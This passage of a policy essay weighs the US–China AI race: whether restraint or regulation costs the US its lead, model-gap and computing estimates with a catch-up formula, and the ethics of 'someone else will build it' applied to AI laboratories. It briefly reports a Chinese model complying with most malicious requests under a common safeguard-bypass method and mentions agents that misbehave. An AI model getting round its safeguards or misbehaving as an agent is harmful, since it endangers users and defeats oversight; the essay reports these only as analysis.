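or 45 percent. Raising America's chance of being first to 95 percent would reduce the total to 42.5 percent. Reforms that cut the American risk from 40 to 30 percent would reduce it to 36 percent. These numbers are invented, and someone who put the American risk at only 5 percent would gain more by extending the lead. But the further ahead America is, the larger the share of the remaining danger that comes from its own government.

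When institutions at home erode, there is less to gain by beating China and less risk worth taking to do it, even though a Chinese victory would be just as bad. Domestic reform also becomes part of the competition, because a country that wins and then becomes a tyranny has lost what it was trying to protect.

### Whether restraint buys enough

Supporters and critics of the rivalry argument agree that a close race is dangerous. Anthropic expects companies in such a race to release models sooner and with less testing, and governments to avoid safety rules for fear of falling behind. Aschenbrenner thinks a country with a two-month lead would have no margin for safety. Both conclude that democracies need a bigger lead, while the critics want governments to stop treating AI as a race.

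Abiri rejects what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that developing AI a month sooner adds more to national security than oversight could by reducing danger. This belief is true only if leads over rivals last, rules slow developers considerably, and being first adds more security than hasty release takes away. He thinks all three assumptions are false.

Abiri's evidence that rules need not slow anyone down is mixed. American regulators' median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process in 1992 and again in later years. But this shows that a well-run regulator is faster than a badly run one, not that regulation causes no delay. Abiri also notes that Baidu, a Chinese internet company, had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while officials assessed it. American companies are therefore wrong to think their Chinese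 rivals face no rules, but the case also shows that rules can cause delay.

He is more convincing about the risks of hasty release. Criminals and terrorists can also use a powerful model, and if someone steals its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, nobody can take them back. A developer that neglects security to save time may let a rival steal its model. Aschenbrenner agrees and worries that China could steal an automated AI researcher and begin its own rapid cycle of improvement.

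Arbel and Tokson describe how racing can weaken control even without theft. It gives companies an excuse to skip tests, and it tempts commanders to let machines make decisions because people are slower. In the war in Ukraine, both sides already use drones that can identify and destroy a target without a person's permission. Arbel and Tokson say that building superintelligence before anyone can reliably align it would be like stockpiling nuclear weapons without protection against accidental explosions.

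Supporters of the rivalry argument reply that America can't end the race by slowing down. If China continues, restraint shortens America's lead and makes a close race more likely. A country two years ahead could stop for six months at the most dangerous moment to check its systems, but a country two months ahead would lose its lead by doing so.

Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. In 2025 only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results. An American government centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. On these figures, a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than an American one even if the Chinese government meant no harm.

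Some supporters also argue that a country that slows down to do safety research gives up its position for good, while its discoveries benefit everyone, including rivals that did not slow down. Abiri answers that early rules on chemical weapons and biotechnology helped the countries that followed them. That comparison is weak, since few generals think chemical weapons decide wars. A better answer is that Americans would benefit from safer Chinese AI. If an accident in a Chinese laboratory could kill Americans, America has reason to help prevent it even if China gives nothing in return.

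The supporters' case depends on using the lead to improve safety, because even a long lead adds no safety otherwise. Aschenbrenner and Amodei say they would use it this way. Hegseth's remark suggests that he would not, because he wants the armed forces to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed. Abiri's objections therefore weaken the White House's version of the argument more than Amodei's, which includes regulation at home.

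### A lead without full speed

Even if all four premises are true, they are reasons to stay ahead, which is different from going as fast as possible. America can also stay ahead by slowing China down, as Amodei proposes, or by keeping its own discoveries secret.

Moving faster can even shrink a developer's lead. When OpenAI released o1, competitors learned which line of research to follow, and once a model is public, rivals can try to distil it. Strict security against spies slows researchers but stops rivals from catching up by theft. Selling advanced chips to China would help American companies pay for faster development but give their Chinese competitors what they lack most. Amodei compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. Someone who accepts the rivalry argument may therefore have good reasons not to release or supply a model.

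Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* outlines a strategy in which America keeps its advantage in computing power, protects its secrets from Chinese espionage, and competes hard in putting AI to use. California's and New York's disclosure laws hardly affect any of these, because complying takes some employees' time but no chips.

Supporters also need to say how much of a lead is enough. If America were 18 months ahead and a 12-month lead were enough, it could spend six months on testing and still be far enough ahead. Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months is one of the few figures supporters have offered. Without such a figure, a politician can use the argument against any delay, however short the delay or large the lead.

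None of the premises is a reason to leave the builders unchecked. If anything, the claim that Chinese control would be worse is a reason for oversight, since it rests largely on American leaders having to answer to courts and voters. A law that forbade the army to use AI against American protesters would give China no advantage. Other checks could be harmful. For example, publishing a military system's weaknesses would help an enemy, and waiting for a committee to approve each use of a defensive drone could lose a battle.

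Amodei wants democracies to use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. He admits that autonomous weapons are a harder case, since the drones that could defend Taiwan could also put down a revolt. He worries most that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, and he suggests that other branches of government help oversee such weapons.

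The rivalry argument and the waiting argument conflict most clearly over delay. Supporters of both could approve if a government passed surveillance laws and let inspectors into laboratories while development continued. But a three-year wait for better courts and inspections would use up even a 24-month lead unless China waited too.

### The same argument in Beijing

A Chinese official can make the rivalry argument by swapping the countries' names. The official could argue that America will build powerful AI whatever China does, as the American president and Action Plan both make clear, and that whoever builds it first gains a lasting advantage. The official could add that American control of it would be worse for China, and that Chinese restraint would achieve little.

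Chinese leaders have already made much of this case. In April 2025, according to Abiri, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that AI is "a strategic technology" and urged officials to master high-end chips and basic software. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony" and obstructing other countries' progress. American export controls are good evidence for his complaint. China's final 2023 rules for chatbots kept the draft's political demands but dropped its general licensing requirement. Abiri thinks competition with America partly explains the change, though he warns that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements and successive versions of its rules.

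An American could be right that a rival's control of powerful AI would be worse, even if a Chinese official would be wrong to say the same. But if China sincerely and mistakenly believed the claim, it would build just as surely as if the claim were true. Each country then sees the other's haste as evidence that its rival will never stop.

This is an example of the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, which responds in kind, leaving both less safe. Arbel and Tokson think that politicians who talk about an AI race may be creating one. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Against Aschenbrenner* also says that Aschenbrenner's chapter makes the dangerous world he predicts more likely. Mateusz gives the example of a commission that advises Congress on China, which recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence.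 The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that China intended to use such a system to gain a decisive advantage.

American talk of a race can't be the only reason China is developing AI. Anthropic notes that China began its main programmes to support its chip industry years before the export controls. Chinese companies also want to sell AI for the same reasons American companies do. China would very probably develop capable AI even if no American politician ever mentioned a race.

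The first premise, however, is the stronger claim that China will build powerful AI *whatever* America does. If China's effort depends even partly on America's, there is another option besides racing and unilateral restraint, in which each country holds back only while the other does. Whether they could keep such a bargain depends on what each would gain by cheating and how soon the other would notice. Proponents of building can't rule out a bargain simply by assuming that China's behaviour is fixed.

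### Who profits from the argument

AI companies have often used the rivalry argument to ask for favourable policies. Abiri collects the proposals they sent to the White House in March 2025, while it was preparing the Action Plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google wanted the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked officials to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment and warned that electricity shortages might drive developers abroad.

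The argument that restricting American technology companies would help China is older than the current AI boom. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation ran advertisements saying that America couldn't let China "get the upper hand". The House of Representatives passed the ban, but it did not become law.

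This record is a good reason to be suspicious of the companies, but it doesn't refute their argument. A vaccine manufacturer profits when people believe its vaccine works, but trials can still show whether it does. Whether China would catch up during an American pause is also a question of fact, whoever benefits from the answer. Anthropic comes close to dismissing its opponents' argument because of their motives when it describes Chinese officials who call export controls futile as "likely angling to influence US policymakers". They probably are, but the controls could still be futile. It would be just as unfair to dismiss Abiri's article because he teaches law at Peking University.

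A company's motives matter more when outsiders have to take its word. Outsiders can estimate how many advanced chips China has from factory output and trade records, but they can't easily check a company's claim that a new testing rule would make America lose its lead, because the company knows far more about its own work than they do.

Another sign of a company's sincerity is whether it accepts the argument even when doing so hurts its business. Anthropic supports strict controls on chip exports to China, but this is weak evidence, because the controls mostly cost chip-makers money and hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Its support for compulsory tests of its own models is better evidence, because the tests could delay its products. If a company objects to such a test, a legislator could ask how many weeks it would take and compare the answer with how many months ahead the company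 says America is.

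## How far ahead the United States is and what a slowdown would cost

Whether the United States could usefully slow down alone depends on how far ahead it is and how quickly China would catch up. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models between four and nine months behind the best American ones. The United States also has roughly nine times as much computing power for AI as China. On those figures, it could probably stay ahead if it slowed down for a year, but not if it stopped for several years.

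### How many months

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, explained its method more fully than most. In April it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated until then, and found it about eight months behind. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and picks the values that best fit the results if a model solves a task with probability

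1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time. CAISI then checks when American models reached V4 Pro's ability. V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

DeepSeek's own test results implied a gap of only two months. The company chose which tests to report, while CAISI fixed its list in advance and included some that weren't public. On one public competition mathematics test, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, and an easy test can't separate two good models. DeepSeek's technical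 paper put the gap higher, at "approximately 3 to 6 months", according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

The gap also varies by skill. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put that Chinese model six months behind overall but only four months behind at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute found two Chinese open models four to seven months behind at hacking, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). Moonshot AI then released Kimi K3 and said it was comparable to the best American models, but it scored 32.2 percent on a joint British and American government test of hacking, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

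Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index. By that measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Percentages make the gap look smaller. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a difference of 2.7 percent in April, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports about 3 percent in October. Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A voter may like two models' holiday plans equally, even if only one of the models could break into a bank's computers. The time a percentage represents also depends on how fast scores rise. A 3 percent gap is three months if scores rise by one percent a month, but a year if they rise by a quarter of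 a percent.

The most recent evidence shows the gap growing. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that by 8 December American companies held all ten top places in the ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 points, 18 fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January the difference was four points. Part of the change comes from a new version of the test, which gives 60 percent of the weight to unpublished questions and 55 percent to complex work by agents. Chinese models do worse on both. But in little more than a month the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

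Even if the scores were perfectly accurate, analysts would disagree about how many months the gap is, because companies release models at intervals. Suppose a Chinese model scores 100 in July, and American models scored 95 in January and 105 in April. The gap is six months counting from the weaker American model and three counting from the stronger. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth trend line through each country's models and compare the lines, as CAISI does. Methods based on public models leave out those that laboratories keep to themselves, so if American companies hold models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is larger than any of these estimates.

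### Computing power

The American lead in chips is much larger than the lead in models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of AI computing capacity at 77 percent and China's at 12 percent, a ratio of more than six to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimated the ratio at about nine to one by October 2026.

Parrack thinks America's real advantage is its larger supply of computing power, because chips can run finished models as well as train new ones. If the United States has nine units of computing power, China has one, and each uses half a unit for research, America has 8.5 units left to run AI workers in offices, factories and the armed forces. China has 0.5, so America can run 17 times as many. A country with that much more computing power could get far more work out of AI even if its model were slightly worse.

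National totals can mislead, though, because American companies compete with one another for chips. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. That advantage would disappear if the Chinese government made four of its leading laboratories pool their chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* similarly argued that China needs only enough chips in one place for a single laboratory to keep up. It estimated that China could match training runs on 100,000 chips and perhaps several times that number, but projected that a frontier model would need millions by 2030. The gap also depends on which companies one compares. Huxiu cites an estimate that a leading American laboratory has over 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek.

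*Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle 2026) argues that people who say pacing would let China win misread China's capabilities. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles, when the United States was ahead. The comparison works well for chips but less well for models, because Chinese developers are close enough behind that a long American halt would let them catch up.

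### Controls and leaks

The main American export controls on chips date from October 2022. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can't buy the Dutch machines that print the finest circuits. According to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, more of its chips come out faulty, and the working ones are slower. The forecasters expect SMIC to still be behind in 2027 and 2028, when they think AI will begin to improve itself very quickly.

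The export controls don't keep all advanced chips out of China. Smugglers bring some in, and Huawei has obtained chips made by TSMC in Taiwan. The American government also makes exceptions. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved Chinese customers. Every chip that gets through, legally or not, lets a Chinese laboratory run more experiments, though it may take months for those experiments to affect its models.

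CNAS (2025), an American think tank, predicted that the US lead would widen as export controls took hold. For a while the controls seemed to have failed, and The Cipher Brief put the lead at two or three months "despite stringent export controls", but the figures from late 2026 fit the CNAS prediction better. They don't prove that the controls widened the lead, since American companies were also using AI to speed up their own research by then.

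Copying a stronger model through distillation lets a company with few chips benefit from a rival's larger supply. CNAS (2026) describes it as a way for Chinese developers to get around the controls. But a speaker in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* said that distillation "keeps you behind", because the copier has to wait for something to copy. Distillation may also explain why some Chinese models are good at some tasks and weak at others. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and The Decoder thought the poor hacking scores of Moonshot's Kimi K3 supported the accusation. Companies try to stop their public models from helping with attacks, so a copier would collect few good examples of hacking. But Moonshot may instead have trained its model for other work.

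The theft of a model's weights would be far worse for America than distillation, because the thief gets the whole model at once. Parrack says American laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a hostile state and would probably need the government's help. A successful theft could erase an eight-month lead overnight. America would still have more chips to run the same model, but it would lose the time it had hoped to spend on safety.

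### Whether China is trying to build the same thing

China's government has said since 2017 that it wants to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its more recent policy is mainly about using the technology. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets no date for superintelligence, but it sets targets for usage of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting that the best models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, and China as betting that putting AI into factories, products and machines will matter more. Consistent with this, The Next Web reports private investment in AI of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, while China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate. The investment figures exaggerate the difference because they leave out government money, which matters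 more in China.

Chinese companies have more ambitious goals than those in the government's plan. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his goal is artificial general intelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it only a starting point and said the final aim was a superintelligence that could improve itself. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on computing and AI over three years. Investors are willing to pay for this work. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but CAISI notes that its market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 to $65 billion in July.

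Astral Codex Ten published a debate among its readers over the claim that the Chinese "don't really believe in recursive self-improvement or superintelligence". Alibaba's public position contradicts this claim, though executives everywhere exaggerate to attract money and staff. The claim is plausible for the government, but outsiders know little about what Xi and his advisers say in private. Chinese leaders could also change their minds. If the United States announced that it was slowing down because AI was becoming too powerful, some of them might decide they had underrated it.

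China will very probably keep building better models, because its companies want to and its factories can use them. There is much less evidence that it would race to superintelligence if America slowed down. Under Parrack's version of pacing, American companies would keep selling and using their existing models, so America could still compete in the practical uses that China's plan emphasises.

The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months has almost no military value, because armies take years to absorb new technology. This is a reason to worry less about losing a few months, except in hacking, where a new model can be dangerous on the day it is finished.

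### How long a lead would last

How much of its lead the United States would lose in a slowdown depends on how China's progress would change, as well as on today's gap. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would become if American companies slowed down. Part of China's progress comes from its own chips, researchers and data. The rest comes from America, through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research, and some of that progress would slow down too.

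A simple formula gives a first answer. Let *L* be the lead in months and let the leader's normal speed be 1. The rival moves at speed *r*, and the leader slows to speed *s*, which is 0 if it stops. The rival catches up after

*L* / (*r* − *s*) months.

If *s* is at least as large as *r*, it never does.

CAISI puts the overall US lead over DeepSeek at eight months. The smallest gap Epoch AI has recorded since 2023 is four months. Parrack estimates that having 3.5 times the computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both sides start with equally good models. The rival's relative speed, *r*, would then be 1/1.9, or about 0.53.

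China has probably been moving faster than a speed of 0.53. At that speed, it would have fallen another 17 months behind over three years, but the gap has averaged seven months. It is therefore safer to consider a rival with a speed of 1 as well. Copying may be one reason China has kept up with so few chips. In the last two rows of the table, the rival normally matches the leader but gets half its speed from copying, and that half shrinks in proportion as the leader slows. The half is an assumption, since nobody has measured the true share.

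| Rival | What the leader does | Time until caught with a 4-month lead | Time until caught with an 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 0.53 | Stops | 8 months | 15 months |
| Speed 0.53 | Halves its speed | 11 years | 22 years |
| Speed 1 | Stops | 4 months | 8 months |
| Speed 1 | Halves its speed | 8 months | 16 months |
| Speed 1, half from copying | Stops | 8 months | 16 months |
| Speed 1, half from copying | Halves its speed | 16 months | 32 months |

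If the slower rival also got half its speed from copying, a complete stop would last 15 or 30 months. Those estimates may be too high, because the figure of 0.53 is based on computing power alone and might already exclude copying.

These results favour a short slowdown. With an eight-month lead, America could stop for six months and still be ahead in every case. Even with a four-month lead, it could add Amodei's 90-day wait once, although repeated waits would add up. Running at half speed loses much less of the lead than stopping does, and against a slow rival it loses almost none. The estimates of 11 and 22 years shouldn't be taken literally, because they depend on the rival being barely faster than the slowed leader. A rival at a speed of 0.7 would close a four-month lead in 20 months and an eight-month lead in 40.

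The table weakens the case for the United States waiting alone until its government is accountable. A three-year halt would use up the lead in every case, and the American intelligence reforms of the 1970s took nearly four years. A government that wanted to keep four months of an eight-month lead would have to use the four-month column, because it could give up only the other four months.

Copying wouldn't slow down immediately either. If American companies stopped training new models but kept selling their current ones, Chinese developers could keep distilling those until they had nearly caught up. The last two rows are therefore too optimistic unless the companies also block copying. Keeping new models from the public would help, but it would also give a few insiders sole use of them.

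A slowdown may also set the United States back less than the formula assumes. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and that the company has warned more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A laboratory that worked more carefully might avoid some of these delays. Development at full speed is clearly slower in practice than in theory, though one company's experience doesn't show that careful work is always as fast.

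### If AI speeds up research

The formula assumes that both countries move at constant speeds, which recursive self-improvement would change. Suppose the leader stops while a rival that starts at a speed of 0.53 doubles its speed every six months. The rival makes about 3.2 months of progress in the first six months, then moves at 1.06. An eight-month lead then lasts ten and a half months instead of 15, and a four-month lead lasts just under seven months instead of seven and a half. Acceleration shortens the longer lead more because the rival has more time to speed up.

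Using AI to speed up AI research could also widen the lead before a slowdown begins. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude rose from under one percent to 26 percent. If such help doubled the leader's speed, the leader could then halve its pace and still progress as fast as it used to, so a rival without equally good AI would not catch up any sooner. Extra chips would also help more once AI did most of the research, because they would let the leader run more AI researchers as well as more experiments.

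America would therefore lose less by slowing down once its models had begun to speed up its research, as long as China couldn't steal or copy them. But people who fear losing control of AI also want a pause most at that stage, when a few months' delay would give up the most progress.

A country that misjudged the slowdown might be able to recover. If America fell four months behind and then resumed at full speed against a rival moving at 0.53 times its speed, it would catch up in eight and a half months. But Parrack's estimate of research speed assumes that both countries have equally good models. A rival that was ahead would have better AI doing its research, which could offset much of America's advantage in chips.

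## Whether refusing matters if someone else will build it

The United States could slow down for a while and stay ahead, but a single company or scientist usually can't hold a technology back, because others are ready to do the same work. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the work if a given person or group refused. An executive who says rivals would carry on if his laboratory stopped is claiming that the laboratory is replaceable. Supporters of the rivalry argument claim the same about a whole country. If they are right, it isn't obvious that refusing to build powerful AI achieves anything, or that building it does any harm.

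### George the chemist

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, an extract from a 1973 book. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which strains the family and harms their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older man doesn't much like it either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on whatever George decides, and that the job would otherwise go to a young chemist without scruples, who would probably push the research harder.

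Utilitarians think the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, so they would normally tell George to take the job. His family would be better off, and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams doubts that this is right, because the calculation leaves out the idea that each person has a special responsibility for his own actions that he doesn't have for other people's.

Some utilitarians try to justify George's refusal by counting side effects, such as his later misery if he takes the job or the example he sets by refusing. Williams thinks this fails. If taking the job is best, a utilitarian has to regard George's guilt as irrational and give it little weight. His example would also have little effect, since hardly anyone would hear about his choice and other chemists have probably made up their minds already. A frontier developer's example could matter more, because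 newspapers everywhere would report its withdrawal.

### Small differences and no difference

Two years later, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, examined the chemist's excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. If this excuse justifies weapons research, it seems to justify nearly anything, since somebody will always take a job as a hired killer or a police torturer. Yet Glover thought that anyone who judges acts by their consequences would find it surprisingly hard to refute.

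People often confuse the excuse that their contribution is too small to matter with the excuse that it makes no difference at all. Glover tests the first excuse with a story. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating, and each bandit steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit tells himself that he has harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that when many small acts add up to a noticeable harm, each person is responsible for a fraction of it, which he calls the principle of divisibility.

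The principle applies to an AI race. Suppose four laboratories are competing, and each one's presence brings powerful AI forward by two months. Society loses eight months, and each laboratory is responsible for two of them. *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of Pomona College class notes on Glover, records a student's objection that one person's share of a harm such as air pollution may be too small to make the act wrong. The objection is fair for drivers in Los Angeles, but each laboratory's share is a quarter of a very large harm, which is still large.

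Divisibility doesn't show that refusing matters when somebody else will step in. A bandit who stays at home saves each villager one bean, but only if no other bandit takes his place.

A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, thinks this reply fails once the act is fully described. George should ask what would happen if every chemist took a weapons job whenever an equally able chemist would otherwise take it, rather than what would happen if every chemist made weapons. Nothing would change if they all did that. Ignoring how other people will react can be disastrous. A country that disarmed because the world would be better if everyone disarmed might be destroyed by a neighbour that didn't.

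The excuse that someone else will build powerful AI is odder when the laboratories making it would replace each other. If two laboratories each build because the other would, each is right about the other, but they could both stop together. A laboratory that sincerely builds only because others would should therefore be willing to stop if the others do.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10 percent or more. He thinks the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence "appeal to the possibility that someone else will develop it anyways". He therefore wants Anthropic, his new employer, to support the right sort of effort to stop anyone from building it until people understand how to do so safely.

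Glover answers the case of George, the weapons chemist, by considering the decision's other effects. If George refuses the job, he might do useful research elsewhere that the other applicants might never have done. His colleagues may think better of weapons research if he takes the job and worse of it if he refuses on principle. Refusing also lets him campaign against weapons research without looking like a hypocrite. He could instead take the job and work slowly on purpose, but he would have to deceive his employer every day, and the habit might spread to the rest of his life.

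Some of these side effects grow by themselves, in what Glover calls spirals. A small party that loses votes looks hopeless and then loses more. People who see others selling a currency sell theirs too. Nobody can say in advance which vote or sale will start the spiral, so an act that seems pointless might matter a lot. Glover admits that side effects aren't always enough reason to refuse the job. An unknown chemist with a large family and no other offers might still do more good by accepting.

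### Reasons that survive full replaceability

Suppose that if George refuses, someone else will deliver the same weapon on the same day, and it will work equally well. George still has four possible reasons to refuse: avoiding complicity, preserving his integrity, setting an example and keeping a norm alive.

Complicity means taking part in a wrong. A getaway driver shares the blame for a bank robbery even if five other drivers wanted the job, because he helped carry it out. Similarly, a company that builds a surveillance system for a dictator can't excuse itself by pointing out that competitors also bid for the contract.

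Integrity means living by one's own deepest commitments. Glover names a similar idea after the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. The idea is that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not with my help. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, gave a reason of this kind for leaving Anthropic. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigns*, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Unlike George, though, Sharma had worked on safeguards, so when he resigned the company also lost work he was proud of.

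Refusing can change what other people do later, even if someone else makes this particular weapon. Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". A chemist who sees George refuse may find it easier to refuse the next offer.

A norm is a shared expectation that people enforce by disapproving of anyone who breaks it. It weakens when people break it without being penalized. The mathematician Alexander Grothendieck wanted such a norm against weapons work. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) recounts that he complained that scientists distanced themselves only "softly" from colleagues who worked with the military, and urged them to impose harsher social and professional penalties.

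Emery-Xu and colleagues expect professional norms to influence modest advances but to fail when a technology would shift the balance of power or make the first company to build it extremely rich. Powerful AI would probably do both. Emery-Xu and colleagues also quote a historian's account of Vienna in 1914, where many of the workers who marched for peace on May Day marched for war against Serbia three months later.

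Complicity and integrity would still be reasons to refuse even if nobody heard about the refusal. Setting an example or strengthening a norm is a reason only if other people notice and change their later choices. If someone else would do the job exactly as George would, he can no longer argue that refusing would delay the weapon, make it more expensive or deprive the laboratory of a rare skill. He also can't argue that he should accept in order to slow the work down.

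### The price of clean hands

In Williams's companion case, a captain in a small South American town is about to shoot twenty captives to discourage protest. He offers Jim, a foreign visitor, the privilege of shooting one and promises to free the rest if he does. The captives beg Jim to accept. Williams claims only that the answer isn't obvious, not that Jim should refuse. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, replies that if Jim refuses, nineteen people he could have saved will die so that he can avoid killing someone himself.

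Glover takes the consequentialist's side. He retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. Her guardian angel tries to pull her out with an onion she once gave a beggar. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and the onion breaks. Glover thinks that people who guard their own virtue at others' expense make a similar mistake.

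Glover also warns that strong moral feelings can mislead. For example, an atheist whose parents took him to church may still feel guilty about staying in bed on Sunday. Solzhenitsyn's principle assumes that doing harm is worse than knowingly letting it happen, and Glover doubts this assumption. He thinks the principle appeals to people partly because they confuse judging acts with judging character. Someone can admire a man who can't bring himself to shoot and still think he should have.

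The consequentialist's reply is strong for powerful AI because the stakes are so large, but it depends on an effect too small for anyone to measure. If a careful laboratory's presence lowered the chance that everyone dies by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected gain would be about eight million lives, which one employee's integrity could hardly outweigh, but if it raised the chance by the same amount, the expected loss would be just as large. An engineer can be much surer that he helped to build something dangerous than that he made it safer, so complicity and integrity have more weight when the evidence is poor.

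Another problem with letting people off whenever their acts make no difference is that, if everyone accepted the idea, people would use bad arguments to excuse terrible behaviour. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Glover's solution is to let the idea be "esoteric", understood only by a few people with special knowledge. AI companies can't use this solution because they give their reasons in public, and anyone who wants to start another laboratory can use the same reasons.

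### What changes when a laboratory leaves

If a frontier developer withdrew, the arrival date of powerful AI might change less than people expect, because rivals a few weeks behind would soon reach the same point. The withdrawal could even speed them up by freeing computing power. Parrack's estimate implies that research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. Suppose four equal laboratories would each need 24 months to build powerful AI. If one leaves and the other three split its chips equally, each has a third more computing power and works about 15 percent faster, so powerful AI arrives after about 21 months.

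A laboratory that kept its chips and used them for safety research would avoid this. Its exit might also reduce the pressure on rivals to hurry, though nobody has measured by how much.

If a laboratory that was more careful than its rivals stopped building powerful AI, safeguards would get worse. Its customers would move to products with weaker protections, and its rivals would lose a source of safety methods to copy. If the laboratory had been no more careful than its rivals, its departure would not weaken safeguards.

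The laboratory's influence is harder to estimate. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies, which also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In its policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, with an exception if competitors didn't meet similar standards.

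In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise, arguing that it would fall behind less responsible companies if it stopped alone. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes Jared Kaplan as saying that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down without regulators' involvement.

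Williams and Freund think it was more honest to drop the promise than to leave in place one the company wouldn't have honoured. They also point out that an actual pause would have been a credible warning and might have prompted governments to act. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, which would be the kind of downward spiral Glover described.

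Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting of the policy. In an interview quoted by a reader of Carlsmith's essay, he said he personally would stop if he believed a model could do unlimited harm and saw concrete signs that it wanted to. If he merely couldn't rule this out, he would ask what stopping would achieve. Announcing that he was stopping might convince the public that the danger was real and create support for regulation, or people might laugh at the "crazy safety doomers" and carry on. He called this an inherently difficult political judgement.

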